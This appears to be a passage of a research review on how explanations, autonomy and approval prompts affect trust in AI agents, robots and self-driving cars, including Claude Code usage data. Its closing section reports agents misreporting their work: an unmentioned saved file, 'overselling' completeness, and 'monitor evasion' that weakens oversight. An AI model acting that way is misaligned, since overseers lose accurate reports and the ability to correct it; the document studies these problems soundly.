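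The content of the messages could also explain the results. Before the turn, the updates gave only the robot's status, for example that it was approaching the bridge, while the message at the turn added a reason. That reason might have raised trust even if the robot had kept to the route. No group heard reasons for expected behaviour, so the experiment can't rule this out. The results fit less well with the idea that people simply trust a robot with a voice, because the voice made no difference before the turn.

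By the end, success or failure mattered more than explanation. Participants whose mission succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission failed. Some of this difference may reflect who happened to be in each group, since participants whose mission later succeeded rated the robot as more benevolent before anyone knew the outcome.

The explanation raised trust whether the mission succeeded or failed. The researchers also expected it to soften the effect of failure, but they found no sign of this (p = 0.445). With about 20 people in each of the four groups, they could have missed a moderate effect. In the failed missions, the explanation was also wrong, since the riverbed had not dried up completely, but there is no sign that participants held this against the robot.

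Participants could not act on the explanation, because the robot followed a fixed path and they had to stay close to it. An explanation can therefore preserve trust among people who cannot act on it, which is evidence that its value does not lie entirely in helping them intervene. It might have done more for people who could refuse the detour, but the experiment did not test this.

The updates did not noticeably increase participants' workload or make their barrel counts less accurate. They were also far shorter than the business students' bullet points.

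### Status messages from an assistant that reorganizes files

An office assistant can also surprise people by moving things they expected to find. *Towards Self-organizing Personal Knowledge Assistants in Evolving Corporate Memories* (Jilek, Schröder and colleagues, 2023) describes cSpaces, a research prototype that groups a person's files, emails and web pages by task and hides those that no longer seem relevant. The researchers also envisage it archiving or deleting some of them.

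In an online study of trust in this assistant, 140 people played the part of an office worker and saw its status messages in three situations. The messages came in three versions:

- the action alone, for example that the assistant had created a new workspace;
- the action and the reason, for example that the person's last four actions all concerned a certain project;
- the action, the reason and a projection, for example that it would move the person's last three actions to the new workspace if further evidence confirmed the change of task.

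Trust in the assistant and the intention to use it rose as its messages disclosed more. But people did not always see a longer explanation as more transparent, and the amount they preferred varied with the situation. Jilek and colleagues conclude that users should be able to adjust the amount of explanation, probably starting with more and reducing it as they get used to the assistant.

The three versions could help separate the effects of reasons and previews, which the shopping experiment presented together. The second version adds only a reason to the first, and the third adds something close to an action preview. But the researchers published only a short summary, without averages or effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much either addition contributed. Participants were also playing a role, and the assistant never touched their own files. Every version described an assistant that acts,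 so the study can't show whether participants would have wanted the same messages from one that only suggested a new workspace.

### Drones that suggest, preselect or decide

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) by contrast varied the drones' autonomy, and the drones gave no reasons. Participants supervised four simulated drones that flew themselves and photographed possible targets. Each target then had to be labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral, so that a supply convoy could take a road without enemies. The researchers varied how much of the labelling the drones did. Each participant completed a five-minute mission in every condition.

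| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone's part | No help with the label | Suggests a label | Selects a label in advance | Chooses and files the label |
| The participant's part | Chooses the label | Chooses the label | Confirms or changes it | Can review and change it |
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
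| Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

The system acted in the full sense only in the veto condition, and its action was mild because participants could change a label after it was filed. The drones missed about 8 percent of the targets and mislabelled about 8 percent of those they found.

Participants' trust ratings hardly differed between the conditions (p = 0.262). The researchers also counted how often participants took photographs by hand, which they treated as a sign of distrust in the drones. By that measure, distrust was highest when the drones only advised. The difference in photograph counts was significant by itself (p = 0.039), but the overall test of ratings and photographs together was not (p = 0.06).

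The evidence for that difference is fragile. The published test statistic for the photographs, 2.68, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, but the published effect size corresponds to 0.039, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. The researchers also analysed only 41 of the 49 participants. They excluded two for limited English and six for extreme scores on trust or photographs, the outcomes they were testing.

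A photograph taken by hand is also an ambiguous sign of distrust. The researchers had told participants that the drones would miss some targets, and taking photographs was the way to fill the gaps. Participants found more of the missed targets in the advice and consent conditions than in the manual one, so extra photographs could mean that they were doing the job well.

In the advice condition, a message reported what a drone "thinks" the target is, whereas in the consent and veto conditions it reported that the drone had "marked" the target. To explain the result, Rebensky and colleagues suggest that "thinks" may have prompted participants to wonder why, which no message told them. This is conjecture, because the wording changed together with the drones' autonomy and the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also had no condition that gave the reason for comparison.

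If the conjecture is correct, participants would have especially welcomed reasons in the advice condition, which would fit the argument that advice also needs reasons. But workload scores were about the same with and without advice, and some participants complained that they still had to label every target themselves. People who resent advice because it saves them no effort might see an explanation as extra reading.

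### The results side by side

| Experiment | System | Factor varied | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margondai and colleagues | Advises | Explanation | Ownership of the decision | Slightly lower with detailed reasons |
| Matschak and colleagues | Advises | Explanation | Following false advice | No clear effect overall, with opposing paths |
| Kox and colleagues | Acts | Explanation | Trust | Higher, but only after an unexpected action |
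| Jilek and colleagues | Acts | Explanation | Trust and intention to use | Higher with more disclosure |
| Rebensky and colleagues | Advises or acts | Autonomy | Trust ratings and photographs taken by hand | Similar ratings, most photographs with advice |

Explanation raised trust in both of the systems that acted, while its effects on people who received advice were small or mixed. Explanation may matter more for actions, or it may generally raise trust and do little for ownership or accuracy. We would expect roughly these results in either case, because the studies of acting systems mainly measured trust, while the studies of advice mainly measured ownership or accuracy.

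Trust is the only outcome with usable figures for both kinds of system. Explanation raised it by about 0.3 points in the car-price experiment and by 1.2 points just after the robot left its route, both on seven-point scales. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.9, close to the interaction of 0.96 in the shopping experiment. But a few minutes earlier, before the robot had done anything unexpected, its updates had no detectable effect on trust. If we count that effect as zero, the same subtraction gives −0.3. The robot's autonomy was the same at both moments, so the apparent agreement with the shopping experiment depends on when the researchers measured trust.

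## Experiments that vary the user's power to approve, stop or undo

Four experiments varied what people could do about a system's actions. Two of them also varied explanation, but each left out a combination of conditions needed to test whether the effect of explanation depends on the person's power. In the robot experiment, explanation raised trust among people who could not refuse the detour. That result does not fit the reading of "high agency" as the person's power rather than the machine's, under which explanation should have little effect on people who can only watch.

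### An agent that asks only when a secret might leak

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, had an agent built on a large language model speak for 450 people in a group chat. The chat was either a weekly work meeting or a family discussion about a trip, and AI characters played the other members. Beforehand, participants wrote down real facts about themselves, including some that they wouldn't want colleagues or relatives to know. The agent then wrote five messages in their name, at one of three levels of autonomy:

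- No autonomy: the participant approved or edited every message before the agent sent it.
- Risk-contingent autonomy: the agent sent messages itself, but if one seemed to contain sensitive information, it waited for the participant's approval.
- Full autonomy: the agent sent everything, and the participant could only watch.

The researchers also varied personalisation. The agent had access to everything the participant had written, everything except the secrets, or no personal information. There were nine conditions in total, with 50 people in each. None of the agents only gave advice, since even the one with "no autonomy" sent the message once the participant agreed.

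A separate AI model checked the messages for sensitive information, and participants at all three levels saw the same warning when it found some. Because the warnings stayed the same while people's power to respond varied, the experiment can show how much that power alone changes trust and perceived control. It can't show whether a warning is worth more to people who can act on it, because no group went without warnings.

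The table compares trust, rated from 1 to 7, with trust in the agent that needed approval for every message. The figures are sums of coefficients from the researchers' model.

| Difference in trust | Agent knew the secrets | Agent knew all but the secrets | Agent knew nothing personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-contingent autonomy | +0.49 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| Full autonomy | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.32 |

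Only the +0.49 is clearly different from zero. When the agent had no secrets to reveal, the detector had almost nothing to detect, and its few false alarms occurred in other conditions, so the risk-contingent agent never paused for these participants. Trust improved only among people who got a chance to intervene. Taking away all power to intervene did not detectably lower trust, even when the agent was revealing secrets.

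Among participants whose agent knew their secrets, those with the risk-contingent agent also rated their control 0.48 points higher on a five-point scale than those who approved every message (95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.84). When no secrets could leak, 86 percent of participants who approved every message felt in control. The share was lowest, at 42 percent, among participants who watched an agent that knew their secrets send everything.

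Zhang and colleagues suggest that fewer approvals could give people more sense of control because constant requests cause decision fatigue and push responsibility onto the user. They didn't measure fatigue, and five short messages are unlikely to cause much of it. Perhaps participants took the pause as a sign that the agent could tell a harmless message from a harmful one, whereas an agent that asks about everything gives no such sign. The questionnaire may also have favoured the risk-contingent agent, because its four statements about control all concerned personal information, and someone could agree with them without feeling in charge of the conversation.

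### Noticing a leak and stopping it

For all 150 participants whose secrets it knew, the agent included at least one secret in its messages. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the messages had contained anything sensitive.

| Out of 50 participants | Approved every message | Approved risky messages | Only watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed sensitive information | 31 (62%) | 34 (68%) | 29 (58%) |
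| Noticed it and removed at least some | 30 (60%) | 28 (56%) | Not possible |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the risk-contingent agent helped people identify leaks. But only three more people identified leaks with it than with the approve-everything agent, and the interval for that difference runs from −13 to +24 percentage points. Slightly fewer of the risk-contingent agent's users went on to remove anything. Neither agent was clearly better at protecting secrets.

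The risk-contingent agent's users also had less control than their ratings suggest. The detector missed 16 percent of leaks, and the agent sent those messages without asking. This happened to 21 of the 50 participants. Users of the approve-everything agent could still catch leaks the detector missed. The researchers had also replaced 11 people for whom the detector missed a leak and never caught one, so a working product with the same detector would probably do worse.

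More than a third of the 150 participants overlooked information they had themselves marked as private, although the software had warned about most of the leaks. Being able to stop a message helps users little if they don't notice what is wrong with it. Explanations might therefore help even users who have full power to refuse, but only if the explanations direct their attention better than these warnings did.

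### Confirming a business trip

*Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which employed adults in Germany used a chatbot to file a travel request, playing an employee on her way from Hamburg to Munich. One version filed the request as soon as it had inferred the details from the conversation. The other listed the details and filed the request only after the participant confirmed them. The abstract gives 451 participants, but the analysis uses 462.

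Participants rated trust, their own autonomy in the task, transparency, ease of use and usefulness. When the researchers tested all five ratings together, the difference between the two versions was barely significant (p = 0.047). When they tested each rating separately and corrected for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in trust (p = 1.000), autonomy (p = 1.000) or transparency (p = 0.213). A joint test can detect a small difference spread over several ratings, but it doesn't show which ratings changed or in which direction, and the paper gives no averages for the two versions.

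With this many people, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of about a third of a standard deviation in any one rating, so a large effect of confirmation on trust or perceived autonomy is unlikely in this task. The request for confirmation combined two things that ought to help, a preview of what the chatbot was about to file and the power to refuse it. But participants had just supplied the details themselves, so they learned little from the preview, and a mistake in a fictional trip would not have harmed them.

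Younger participants rated both versions as more transparent (p = 0.005) and more useful (p < 0.001) than older participants did. The paper found no significant interaction between age and confirmation (p = 0.159), and its conclusions agree, although one sentence in the results suggests that age changed the effect of confirmation. Hennekeuser and colleagues propose that chatbots could infer users' ages and adjust how often they ask for confirmation, but their data don't support doing so.

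### Asking a driver's permission in 2019

Researchers studied approval in cars before language-model agents existed. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, put 32 people in a driving simulator with a car that did all the driving. Each person took four short drives:

- The car gave no explanation.
- It explained each unexpected action seven seconds beforehand, for example "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead."
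- It explained within a second after acting.
- It gave the reason and asked for permission, for example "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" If the driver refused, the car did not act.

The paper describes the car that asked permission as having a lower "degree of autonomy", in line with the one-dimensional view of automation.

Drivers rated their trust after each drive, and they gave the car that explained in advance higher ratings than the car that gave no explanation (p = 0.013), the car that explained afterwards (p = 0.018) and the car that asked permission (p = 0.04). When drivers ranked all four drives at the end, however, advance explanation and asking permission did not differ significantly (p = 0.308). Asking permission may have lowered the car's trust ratings because the questionnaire included competence, and drivers saw the car that asked as less intelligent than the car that explained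 in advance (p = 0.041). In the ranking, drivers decided for themselves what trust meant.

The advance explanations raised trust among drivers who could not refuse. These drivers could still use the seven seconds to prepare for a sudden stop or turn.

The comparison with the car that asked permission is weaker. Each kind of drive included different events, and a car that reports unclear lane lines may seem less reliable than one that reports traffic, regardless of who makes the decision. Du and colleagues also did not include a drive in which the car asked permission without giving a reason, so they could not test whether explanation matters more to drivers who can refuse.

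### Buttons and explanations in a self-driving car

For the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, Avgousti gave 36 people in a virtual-reality car two buttons. One made the car more cautious for seven seconds, and the other overrode it, forcing it to stop or keep going. Everyone drove first with neither buttons nor explanations, then with only the buttons, and finally with both. In the last drive, half the participants heard explanations such as "The car is stopping. Obstacle ahead", and the other half read them on the screen.

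| Comparison in the last drive | Difference in trust (1 to 7) | Difference in button presses |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken against written explanations | +0.25 (p = 0.469) | +1.06 (p = 0.519) |
| People who liked the buttons against the rest | +0.68 (p = 0.047) | −2.34 (p = 0.184) |
| People who liked the explanations against the rest | +1.11 (p = 0.124) | −2.04 (p = 0.143) |

Only one of the six differences is significant, and it doesn't show that buttons increase trust. Everyone had buttons in the last drive, and Avgousti measured trust in the car only after that drive. People who already trusted the car may have been more inclined to like its buttons. Given the published averages and standard deviations, the difference of 1.11 points should also have been significant, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

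At the end, 32 of the 36 participants ranked the drive with both buttons and explanations as the most comfortable, but it was also the last drive, when they had the most practice. In the drive with buttons alone, participants had instructions to press them often, and pressing too much could cause a minor collision. Even so, 24 people preferred that drive to the one with neither feature, and 12 preferred the reverse. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 15.

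The two car experiments cover all four combinations of explanation and power only when taken together, and they differ too much to combine their results.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No power to intervene | Du and colleagues; Avgousti | Du and colleagues |
| Power to intervene | Avgousti | Du and colleagues; Avgousti |

### Separating the machine's power from the person's

Even a complete version of that table would not compare different levels of machine power, since both cars acted in every drive. To separate the two readings of "high agency", researchers need to vary whether the system advises or acts, whether it explains, and whether the user can reverse the result. This 2 × 2 × 2 design has eight conditions.

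Suppose participants book flights with real money and keep whatever they don't spend. The assistant either recommends a flight for the participant to buy or buys it without asking. Some tickets can be cancelled for free within ten minutes, and others can't be cancelled at all. Some participants get a short reason for the choice, either with the recommendation or at the moment of purchase. If the assistant that buys without asking gave its reason earlier and let participants object, they would have power over the purchase even when the ticket was non-refundable.

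People who receive advice can always decline it before they buy anything. If explanation helps only people who can respond to it, it should help with both kinds of advice and with reversible actions, but not when the assistant has already bought a ticket that can't be cancelled. The invented figures below show how much explanation would raise trust if only the user's power to respond mattered, if only the machine's power mattered, and if both did.

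| Effect of explanation on trust | Advice, reversible | Advice, final | Action, reversible | Action, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's power matters | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| The person's power matters | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Both matter | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.2 | 0 |

Subtracting advice from action gives the interaction between autonomy and explanation, once for reversible tickets and once for final ones. If only the machine's power matters, it is +0.9 for both. If only the person's power matters, it is 0 for reversible tickets and −0.8 for final ones. If both matter, it is +0.9 and −0.3. The three-way interaction is the difference between these two results:

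three-way interaction = (interaction, reversible) − (interaction, final)

It is 0 for the machine's power, +0.8 for the person's power and +1.2 for both. A positive result would show that the power to reverse an action changes what an explanation is worth. To test whether the machine's power matters too, researchers would check the interaction for reversible tickets alone, which is 0 in the second row of the table and +0.9 in the third.

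The shopping experiment covers only the reversible half of this design, because participants could undo everything the assistant did. Its interaction of +0.96 on trust fits the first and third rows but not the second. The firefighting experiment doesn't cover the other half either, because participants could take decisions back from both agents. The robot's detour and the advance explanations in the driving simulator suggest that explaining an action people can't stop can still raise trust, which favours the first row. But in both cases people heard the reason before or during the action and could prepare for what followed. Neither experiment included advice for comparison.

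Making a ticket final also raises the stakes, because mistakes become more expensive. If people want explanations more when the stakes are higher, this could hide the effect of losing the power to cancel. To lower the stakes without letting participants cancel, researchers could add a condition in which they automatically refund bad purchases.

They should also plant some bad choices, count how many participants cancel them, and ask participants whether they knew that they could cancel.

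The experiment would have to be large. With separate groups of equal size in all eight conditions, N people in total and ratings with a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the three-way interaction is 64σ²/N. If σ is 1 point, researchers would need about 784 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction of 0.8 points. If each person used both the advising and the acting assistant, and their two ratings correlated at 0.5, about 196 people would be enough. To conclude that only the machine's power matters, researchers would need a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude an interaction of about +0.8 points.

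## Surveys, interviews and records of real use

The shopping, firefighting and driving experiments were short and used tasks that the researchers invented. Surveys, interviews and usage records can cover people's own work, sometimes over months, and collect their reasons in their own words.

Surveys, interviews and records of real use can't show by themselves that autonomy changes the effect of explanation, because people often choose both how much autonomy to give a system and whether to read its explanations. Suppose a survey finds that, among travellers whose assistant buys tickets, those who read its explanations trust it 1.0 point more than those who don't. Among travellers whose assistant only recommends flights, the gap is 0.3 points. The readers in the first group may have switched on automatic buying because they already trusted the assistant, while the non-readers' employers switched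 it on for them. The apparent interaction of +0.7 points would then come from differences in the travellers' prior trust rather than from the explanations.

### Students and an agent that sends email

Pochampally and colleagues recruited their 20 students from computer science courses at Virginia Tech. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. Each student's session lasted about 45 minutes and used invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several measures, each with a single question, including how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

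| Task | Stakes and reversibility, as the researchers classed them | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low, reversible | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate, irreversible | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate, reversible | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low, reversible | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
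| Check an assignment before submission | High, irreversible | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted the agent to ask first far more in the email task than in any other, and they trusted it significantly less there than in every other task except schedule planning. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that irreversible actions visible to other people probably reduce trust, and that high stakes alone don't.

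Pochampally and colleagues also classed the submission check as irreversible, but in that task the agent only identified the final version and looked for missing materials. The student would still have had to submit it. The email was therefore the only task in which the agent took an action that reached another person, so the comparison is close to one between action and advice. They acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways and call for a factorial experiment that varies reversibility and visibility separately.

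Students also rated the agent's success on the email task 0.95 points below the average for the other four tasks. Their trust was 0.78 points lower, so worse results could account for some or all of the lost trust. Worse results are a less convincing explanation for the demand for approval, which rose by about two points. The tasks came in the same order for everyone, with the email second, so the surprise of seeing it sent may have influenced the later ratings.

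The researchers inferred regret from written answers about the most confusing or risky part of each task, because the questionnaire had no rating for it. In the email task, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the message without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. But the students had been asked to name a confusing or risky part, so these answers don't show how strongly they regretted delegating. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a review.

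At the end, 15 of the 20 students asked for better previews before actions and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. They agreed more strongly with wanting to approve important actions (4.60) than with wanting to see more of the agent's reasoning or plans (4.00). These students seem to have valued the chance to see and refuse an action at least as much as knowing the reasons for it.

### How much driving people leave to a car

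In *Information vs situation* (2025), an online study from Uppsala University, 206 people with driving licences imagined sitting in a self-driving car. They saw still images of two scenarios, each divided into three scenes. In the first, another car cut in dangerously on a busy highway and the self-driving car braked. In the second, the self-driving car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and a school then came into view.

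The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to a display showing only navigation and speed. The other half saw everything the car was processing and the action it recommended. In each scene, participants chose what they would do, and the researchers converted the answers to the car industry's levels of driving automation. Taking over the driving counted as level 0, and checking a phone while the car drove counted as level 3. Because participants chose the level of autonomy, the study can test whether information leads people to accept more autonomy, but not whether information matters more at higher levels.

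| Effect of the fuller display | Highway | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| On trust | Higher once the other car had cut in | Higher only when the car slowed down |
| On the level of autonomy chosen | No significant difference | Higher only when the car slowed down |

The scenario affected how much autonomy people would accept much more than the display did. When a random participant who saw the suburb first is paired with one who saw the highway first, the suburb participant would accept more autonomy in about 68 to 81 percent of pairs, depending on the scene and counting ties as half. When the car slowed down in the suburb, the corresponding figure for the fuller display against the simpler one was about 60 percent.

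The fuller display may have helped at that moment because drivers could not see why the car was slowing, whereas on the highway they could see the other car cutting in. This would fit the experiment with the robot that left its planned route, where updates raised trust only after the robot did something unexpected. But the two scenarios also differ in speed and danger, so this explanation is only plausible.

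Participants' trust was fairly stable between the two scenarios (a correlation of 0.616), but the level of autonomy they chose was less stable (0.342). Someone who trusts a car can still prefer to drive it themselves on a busy highway.

The evidence for the effects of information is weaker than the published p-values suggest. Judging by the effect sizes, the tests were one-sided, which makes it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction. The p-value of 0.0017 for average trust on the highway is probably a misprint for 0.017. Participants also only imagined the danger and might have chosen differently in a moving car.

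A few participants explained their answers in comments, which Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025) reproduce in *I don't like things where I do not have control*, an early report of the study. One felt safe but still preferred to take over, and another would have been happier knowing they could take over. None of these participants asked for more information, but the question was about trust and did not prompt them to mention it.

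Perceived risk may even reverse the effect of explanation on trust. *Information vs situation* describes an experiment by Ha and colleagues (2020) that varied a self-driving car's explanations and the risk of the situation. When people perceived little risk, they trusted the car most if it gave a cause for its behaviour and least if it gave no explanation. When they perceived high risk, this order was reversed. Researchers who make an action irreversible therefore can't assume that the higher stakes will make explanations more welcome.

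### Approvals, interruptions and plans in a coding agent

Anthropic has published detailed usage records for Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent originally asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Each request is an action preview that the user can refuse. Users can also switch the requests off.

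Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needed no approvals | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
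| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but their higher interruption rate could also come from harder tasks, as the company notes. Users who disliked working with the agent may also have given up before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group. People also interrupt for reasons other than preventing harm. In 32 percent of cases they supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

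A high approval rate doesn't show whether users read permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of them, and suggests that many click through by reflex. But if almost all the commands are harmless, careful readers would approve almost all of them too.

A test with planted commands gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, which fits what Anthropic calls "approval fatigue". Testers working on someone else's project may be less careful than people protecting their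 own files, so the rates may not apply to ordinary users.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users may pay more attention to previews that describe the whole approach, although some rejections may only be requests for changes, and plans may contain more to object to.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that users made about 70 percent of decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of decisions about how to do it. A plan mainly concerns what to do, while a command mainly concerns how to do it.

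In the same analysis, the agent produced an average of 2,400 words of output per turn, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Typical sessions had about four turns. For users who seemed expert in the task, each prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. The benefit of the shopping assistant's short messages may not carry over to output this long.

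These records don't show whether users read a plan before accepting it or how much they trusted the agent, and they don't compare requests that include a reason with requests that don't. The figures also come from a company describing its own product, and the post about approvals argued for a change to that product. From August 14, 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans were to start in "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks actions in place of the user. In the planted-command test, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. If most people stop seeing permission requests, later records will contain less evidence about how they respond to previews.

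Outside researchers have begun to work with such data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and groups at Stanford and Oxford each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and that over half of conversations involved delegating work that affects others or is hard to undo. None of the early findings concern how users approve actions, interrupt the system or read its plans. A company could test the effect of explanation directly by adding a one-line reason to a random half of its AI's permission requests and checking whether the reasons made users better at refusing harmful requests.

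### When an agent's account of its actions is wrong

Unlike the shopping assistant, whose messages were scripted, a deployed agent writes its own account of what it did, and that account may be incomplete or wrong. When OpenClaw planned the students' schedules, it also saved a file to their folder. Eight of the 20 students were surprised to find the file, and one complained that the agent had not mentioned it.

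*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looks for more serious problems in records of coding sessions. One is "overselling", in which an agent suggests that its work is more complete or better tested than the record supports. Another is "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens oversight or review of its work. The study ran each model on a different, non-random set of data, so its results are not a reliable basis for ranking the models.

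Models can give confident answers without good grounds. In a pilot with outside researchers, Claude read conversations and answered questions about them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one even when the conversation offers little evidence. In a hypothetical example, it infers that someone dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. The warning concerns descriptions of other people's conversations, but an agent asked to explain its own action could similarly give a reason whether or not that reason influenced the action.

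Anthropic's figures on oversight have a similar weakness. Anthropic used Claude to estimate that a person was involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions agents took through its public API. Anthropic checked such judgements and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower.

A false explanation can raise a user's trust while leaving them worse off. Suppose an assistant books 100 flights for a traveller and gets 20 of them wrong. The figures below are invented and are based on the assumption that she checks less when an explanation reassures her, although people who trust a system more don't always rely on it more.

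| Invented data | Bookings checked | Mistakes found | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account | 50 at random | 10 | 10 |
| Accurate account that reveals every mistake | The 20 with mistakes | 20 | 0 |
| Account that always reports success | 10 at random | 2 | 18 |

Her average trust could rise with either kind of account, so a trust questionnaire might not distinguish between them. An imperfect account can still help. If it revealed 15 of the 20 mistakes and she checked only those bookings, she would miss the five it gave her no reason to check, which is still fewer than she would miss with no account.

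A false account is more dangerous when the assistant acts, because a traveller who doesn't buy the ticket herself has fewer chances to notice the error. Norman's argument for feedback therefore supports accurate status reports, not just more explanation.

Software other than the model can supply some of this information. It can display the exact command that is about to run, and Pochampally and colleagues suggest a running log of the files an agent touches. But the test with planted commands showed that accurate information is not enough if nobody pays attention to it. Reasons are harder to verify than actions, because a user can confirm from a log that the assistant bought the 9:40 flight, but not that it did so because the flight was the cheapest.
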